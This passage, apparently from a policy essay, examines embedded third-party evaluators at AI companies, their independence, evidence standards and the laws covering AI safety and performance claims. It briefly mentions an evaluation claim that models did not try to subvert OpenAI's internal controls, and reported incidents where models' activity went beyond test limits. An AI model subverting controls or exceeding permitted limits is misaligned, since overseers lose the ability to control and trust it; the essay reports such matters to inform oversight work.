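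Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits publicly as essential to the deal. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavorable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

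This is less than Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as valuable and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but he argues that they don't meet Altman's pledge.

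Evaluators can also have a stake in the result without being paid. A group that depends on AI companies for early access has a reason to avoid offending them, and its staff may hope to work for one later. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a contract job than an independent assessment.

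The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to set minimum standards in a September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, refuse payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the companies. The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot.

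Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. For example, its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it, and the evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop a company from rewarding a friendly evaluator with future access. These are reasonable complaints about the rules, but they don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's survey, written while the company held a veto, is some evidence against such softening.

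One partial remedy is to let someone outside management choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, can request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make sure that evaluation results are useful, which remains a problem even if companies keep their promises of access. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still give the public no good reason to believe a particular claim.

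Access to internal records can provide very different amounts of evidence, depending on how many records an outsider examines and who picks them. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 claims that the model never copies customers' bank details without permission, and lets an outsider examine records of its work. If the outsider picks 100 sessions at random and finds no copying, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is about 3%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. With 10,000 sessions, it falls to about 0.03%. If the developer picks the sessions, neither sample supports any such limit.

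The claim also has to be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify individual safety claims and publish the results. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI takes this approach. One of the claims is that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use, which a single well-documented attempt would disprove.

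*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Companies release models so often that the findings from a single six-week visit soon go out of date. The paper also recommends a clear route for evaluators to escalate disputes with the company.

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardized testing tools. Taylor founded CAISI and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, so he knows the problem from both roles but may also have a commercial interest in the solution. The same approach could extend to the benchmark tables that companies publish at launch. Each company would send its model to an outside body about a week before release, and that body would run every model in the same harness and publish the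 scores. Car makers accept similar outside testing from Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997. To protect the testing body's independence, several funders could share its costs, with no AI company on its board.

### What worries the companies?

Giving outsiders access to a model can put other people at risk, as well as trade secrets. Criminals could use a stolen copy of the model's weights without safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the limits of a test. Some computer-security tests are run with a model's safeguards deliberately lowered, so a tester's mistake can harm a third party.

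Evaluators also need secrecy, to keep their private test questions out of companies' training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that any arrangement has to protect both sides. Letting evaluators work on the company's premises, as OpenAI does, reduces the risk of a model leaking but may make it easier for the company to obtain the test questions.

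Providing access also takes money and staff time. OpenAI is giving Transluce computing power, devices and a workspace, and OpenAI's researchers have to explain their work to several groups at once. A large company can do this more easily than a small one, so a rule that required the same access from every developer could favor the largest.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many older tests treated models like chatbots, which doesn't suit a model that works for hours with tools. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a guide to its coding harness, which probably helped METR get the model's best performance. But an evaluator that always uses the company's setup may miss problems that appear in other setups.

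### What do the rules require?

None of the main rules generally requires a company to run or publish an ablation. They differ in what else they cover:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Stated limitations | Ordinary performance claims | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, but mainly for regulators and businesses that build on the model | No | Yes |
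| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only intended uses and restrictions on use | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Much as in California | No | Yes |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Internal safety controls |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Yes, if an omission would mislead customers | Yes | Only if the company makes misleading claims about them |

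The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the duties in the EU's AI Act apply either way. Signatories with the most powerful models must send the AI Office a model report that describes the severe risks they tested for, the results and their reasons for releasing the model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code requires "appropriate" access for these evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice.

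The public doesn't get the full model report. The company has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company that breaks its duties under the Act or gives the Commission misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. In the report, the developer must summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require it to use any. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describes what kind of information it removed and why. The law prohibits materially false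 or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith, so it wouldn't normally cover an inflated coding score. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the California law and also concerns severe risks. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

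The White House accord goes further on outside audits but has less legal force. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The accord is voluntary, so a false statement to an auditor would not in itself lead to a fine.

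The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims to customers, including a company's claims about its own safety practices. It is also the only body on this list with clear power over ordinary performance claims. A company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before advertising it. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general text, and Workado had developed it only for academic writing. Workado had to notify its customers and stop making claims it couldn't support. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

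CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena doesn't mean that either company broke the law. According to Axios, Anthropic has said that the investigation could be costly and lead it to change how it designs its models.

Investors can sue a company that sells shares to the public over materially false statements in its stock offering documents. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. The risk of a lawsuit gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about that claim that it would not have in a blog post.

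If Heron's developer advertised a 71% score that it had never measured, the FTC could demand its evidence. But if a release report wrongly credited the eight-point gain to the memory layer, the developer would probably face no legal consequences unless it also used the claim to sell Heron 2 or its own shares.
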